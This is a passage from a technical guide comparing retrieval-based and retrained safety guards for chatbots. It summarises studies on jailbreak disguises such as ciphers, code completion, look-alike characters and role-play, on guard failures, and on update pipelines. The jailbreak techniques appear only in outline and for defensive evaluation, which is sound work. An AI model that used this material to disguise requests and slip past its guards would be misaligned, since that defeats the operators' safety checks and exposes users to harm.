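The undisguised prompts were too easy to show a difference between the two guards. Class-RAG's biggest lead was on prompts from the similar set disguised with look-alike characters, where it scored 0.805 against the fine-tuned guard's 0.697. On the less similar set, it did worse than the fine-tuned guard when the disguise merged or split words. With a different encoder, Class-RAG's averages were 0.912 and 0.901, so it lost its lead on the less similar set.

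Both guards were fine-tuned, so these scores measure what retrieval adds to a trained guard. They don't show that stored examples can replace training. Class-RAG's much larger gain from the examples added for I2P++ doesn't show this either, because Chen and colleagues never fine-tuned the ordinary guard on those examples.

### Learning from one example of an attack

An early comparison of the two approaches favoured retraining. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested five ways to update a guard after seeing a few examples of a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety measures. The benchmark has six kinds of jailbreak, including one that hides the harmful request in unfinished computer code and one that writes it in a cipher. After each update, the researchers tested the guard on new requests using the same jailbreak, on altered versions of it (such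 as Morse code in place of the original cipher), and on harmless queries.

All five methods started by using a language model to generate more examples. For each kind of jailbreak, the model made 1,000 attempts to write variants that used the same trick to ask for something else harmful. One method stored the observed attacks and the variants, and put the five examples most similar to each query into the guard's prompt. Another fine-tuned the guard on the attacks, the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts, then adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

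Fine-tuning worked best. After one observed example of each kind of jailbreak, it cut the success rate of the same attacks by 99.6% and of the altered ones by 93.6%, averaged over three protected models. It also increased refusals of harmless queries the least. The guard given five stored attacks blocked fewer attacks of both types, but it handled altered attacks better than text-pattern filters did.

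Much of fine-tuning's success came from the variants. About 12% of attacks still succeeded when the researchers trained the guard on copies of the one observed attack, compared with about 1.3% when they trained it on the full set of variants.

The comparison put stored examples at a disadvantage because the memory held only attacks, with no harmless look-alikes, and the guard had not been trained to use retrieved examples, unlike the one Chen and colleagues trained for Class-RAG. The fine-tuned guard also trained on harmless prompts from the same collection as the harmless test queries, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge partly explains its low refusal rate. The models are also old, so the exact ranking may not hold for current guards.

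### A guard retrained in production

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guard that the Chinese security company Sangfor has been retraining in production since April 2026. They object to guards that store past attacks because somebody has to encounter an attack before it can be stored, and because such guards generalise weakly to variants.

Retraining also requires encountering an attack first, since Sangfor's system starts work on a new threat only after staff have at least 30 examples. As for weak generalisation, Ming and colleagues didn't test a memory-based guard, and Membrane, using its memory of one type of attack, kept an average of 87% to 88% of its score against other types.

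Their own results strongly support retraining. Once staff confirm a new threat, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts, and automatic checks send faulty ones back for repair. The system keeps every prompt that the current guard gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and some easier ones. It then trains a new guard with 1.7 billion weights on all the prompts kept so far. A round takes 16 hours, or 24 if the guard needs a second stage of training, including about two hours of staff time. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

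These are F1 scores out of 100:

| New threat | Original guard | After six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 |
| Requests framed as role-play | 84.1 | 97.9 |
| Requests written in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 |

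Ming and colleagues chose these threats because they were getting past the original guard, so its low scores are unsurprising. The retrained guard also scored 92 to 97 on attacks that the researchers reproduced from other papers, which suggests it had learned more than the style of Sangfor's traffic. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write its training prompts are weak in such languages. Staff then took over.

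An operator with a pipeline like this saves less than a day by storing examples instead of retraining. But Sangfor had to build the pipeline first, and each round uses eight H100 GPUs for about six hours. A company that retrains by hand saves days or weeks by storing examples.

### Side effects

In a voting guard, a stored example can affect only the queries that retrieve it, whereas fine-tuning can change any answer. Choi and colleagues compared the two methods by fine-tuning a guard on the same interactions used to build Membrane's memory. They left out one type of attack at a time and tested on it.

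| Guard | Harmful prompts let through | Harmless prompts refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.9% | 17.5% to 20.4% | 88.9 |
| Membrane, fixed memory | 23.5% | 2.5% to 5.0% | 84.8 |
| Membrane, updated during the test | 12.7% | 3.6% to 5.4% | 90.9 |

Membrane scored better than the fine-tuned guard only when it could learn from the new attack as it arrived, which the guard couldn't do. When both had the same information, fine-tuning had the better combined score, largely because it made the guard refuse more prompts of every kind. The fine-tuned guards refused 94.1% of OR-Bench-Hard, a separate collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The same model refused 56.9% before fine-tuning and 33.5% with Membrane's memory. A company with mostly harmless traffic would probably prefer Membrane's errors.

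Better training can avoid this problem. Sangfor's original guard blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play prompts, and the version retrained on role-play blocked 1.7%. The retraining data included harmless look-alikes and material from every earlier round. Over the six rounds, the guard's score rose on five of six general safety benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the sixth. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that retraining a guard for new kinds of input lowered its average F1 on eight standard benchmarks by only 0.35 points.

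The worst result comes from *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples cut its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 85% to 0%. Adding a training penalty for changes to the activations that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones kept the rate at 75%. The test had only 20 harmful prompts, and an ordinary guard update should do less damage because it trains on safety labels instead of general instruction-following. But the experiment is a good reason to run the full regression set even when the new training data contains nothing harmful.

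Edits can also have wide effects when a language model interprets them. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) built a hate-speech classifier that retrieves passages from a written policy. They added three groups to the policy's list of protected people. Without retraining, the classifier scored an F1 of 0.972 on posts about those groups, close to its 0.988 on the original groups. Removing a group worked well for posts about that group but affected others. When they removed furries (fans of human-like animal characters), detection of hate against Trump voters fell from 94.1% to 86.4%.

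### Reversing a change

An operator can undo a bad edit to a voting guard by deleting or relabelling one entry. Nobody can remove a single lesson from a network's weights, but after a bad round of retraining the operator can restore the previous weights. This also discards everything useful from that round. Sangfor makes restoring simple by training each version from the same base model, so a rejected round doesn't affect the next one.

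Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, propose a compromise. Their system has several small guards, each for one kind of threat, and a router that decides which guards check a conversation. To handle a new threat, developers train another guard and update the router, leaving the existing guards unchanged. This preserved performance on older threats better than fine-tuning a single guard on one threat after another. The router still needs retesting, because it can fail to send a conversation to a guard that would have caught the threat.

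### Running costs

Retraining costs money each time, while searching stored examples adds some computation to every query, though only a little for a vote among a few thousand examples. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes guards that search the chatbot's own activations and so don't need a separate classifier, though an update to the chatbot could disrupt the guard.

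Memories take much more time and computation to use when a language model has to read them. On Choi and colleagues' hardware, Membrane took 12.9 seconds and 6,895 tokens to check an average prompt. Removing the step that discards irrelevant entries cut the time to 2.3 seconds but lowered the combined score from 93.4 to 91.7. A small fine-tuned guard like Sangfor's has no retrieved text to process, so retraining suits heavy traffic better once a threat is well understood.

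A memory is a better choice than retraining when traffic is light and few mistakes are reported. Kim and colleagues designed LiSA for organisations that receive only occasional, unreliable reports, which are a poor basis for repeated fine-tuning. LiSA uses a language model to write rules only for new reports, so an update doesn't take more computation as the memory grows.

Voting can also be less accurate than a trained layer on the same encoder, as it was in Google DeepMind's visual memory. A company should measure the difference on its own prompts before replacing a trained classifier with voting.

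### What a better guard leaves unchanged

Neither editing the guard's memory nor retraining the guard changes what the chatbot can do. If a request for a fake bank message gets past the guard, or somebody reaches the chatbot through a route without one, the chatbot's weights still let it write the message.

The chatbot's own training therefore matters a great deal. In Choi and colleagues' tests on HarmBench without a guard, Qwen3-8B answered 77% to 94% of the disguised harmful prompts, depending on the disguise, while GPT-5 Mini answered 1% to 11%. But GPT-5 Mini failed to refuse 48% to 65% of harmful tasks for AI agents, so a well-trained model may still need a guard.

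Changing examples and retraining both repair a network after it has failed. Peng and colleagues warn that responding quickly may not be enough when a single harmful output can cause great damage. For subjects where that is a risk, a company should restrict access or use a model that lacks the capability, because neither method can undo the damage from the first harmful output.

### Storing examples first and retraining later

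The company can use both methods by storing examples immediately and training on them later. None of these papers tests that sequence, but a rough calculation shows when it helps. Suppose, as before, that attackers make 500 attempts a day. Storing examples takes two hours and then stops 90% of attempts. The table shows how many attacks succeed before a retrained guard is ready.

| Time to retrain | Retraining only | Storing examples first |
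|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | about 330 | about 70 |
| Two weeks | 7,000 | about 740 |

Storing examples first prevents most of the successful attacks in both cases, but it prevents many more in total when retraining is slow. The calculation assumes that attackers keep using the same kinds of wording, and it leaves out false alarms. At the 50% threshold in the earlier shadow run, the stored examples would block about 28,000 extra harmless requests over two weeks. If the retrained guard can catch the attack without those false alarms, the company has good reason to retrain soon.

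The stored examples are a useful start for training, but a handful isn't enough. Peng and colleagues' results suggest generating many variants, and Sangfor's suggest pairing them with harmless look-alikes. A person should review the original examples first, because a false one is easy to delete from a memory but hard to remove from the network's weights. The company should also leave out prompts that someone might later ask it to delete.

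Labels that depend on a policy that may change are usually better left in the memory. Mishra and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on one set of definitions had trouble following new ones. The company could train its guard to recognise requests for fake bank messages, which the company will always want to block, and keep its rules on lock-picking in the memory.

Before releasing the retrained guard, the company should test it with the new stored examples switched off, using variants that appear in neither the memory nor the training data. Otherwise the stored examples could hide that training hadn't worked. If the guard passes, the company can test whether removing some of those examples reduces false alarms. If training changed the encoder, the company also has to re-embed the memory and repeat the checks for an encoder change.

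Sangfor's system also uses stored examples to find new threats. It measures each conversation's average distance from its ten nearest training examples, groups the conversations that are unusually distant, and sends any group of at least 30 to staff. A company with a searchable memory could do the same with little extra work, although this method would miss attacks that closely resemble harmless prompts in the memory.

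### Which response suits which failure

The table assumes a voting guard unless it mentions another kind.

| Failure | What to do first | When to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant stored example has the wrong label | Relabel it and look for similar mistakes | If the encoder or a classifier also trained on the wrong label |
| A new attack has no relevant examples nearby | Store several variants with harmless look-alikes | If new rewordings keep getting through |
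| The encoder places harmful and harmless prompts together | Store examples as a temporary measure, if they pass the false-alarm test | As soon as possible; retrain or replace the encoder, then re-embed the memory |
| A whole category of harm is missing | Store examples of the most common requests | Once there are enough reviewed examples to generate varied training data |
| The guard blocks harmless prompts | Store them as "safe", or let them veto a trained classifier | If a language-model guard keeps ignoring the safe examples |
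| The policy has changed | Relabel every affected example in one release and update any written rules | If a fine-tuned guard still follows the old policy |
| Attackers disguise text with punctuation or unusual characters | Clean up the text before encoding it | If software can't reliably reverse the disguise |
| Somebody asks the company to remove their data | Delete the entry, its near-copies and anything derived from it | If any part of the system trained on the data |
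| The chatbot has a capability that nobody should be able to use | Restrict access to the chatbot | Retrain or replace the chatbot, since changing the guard won't remove the capability |
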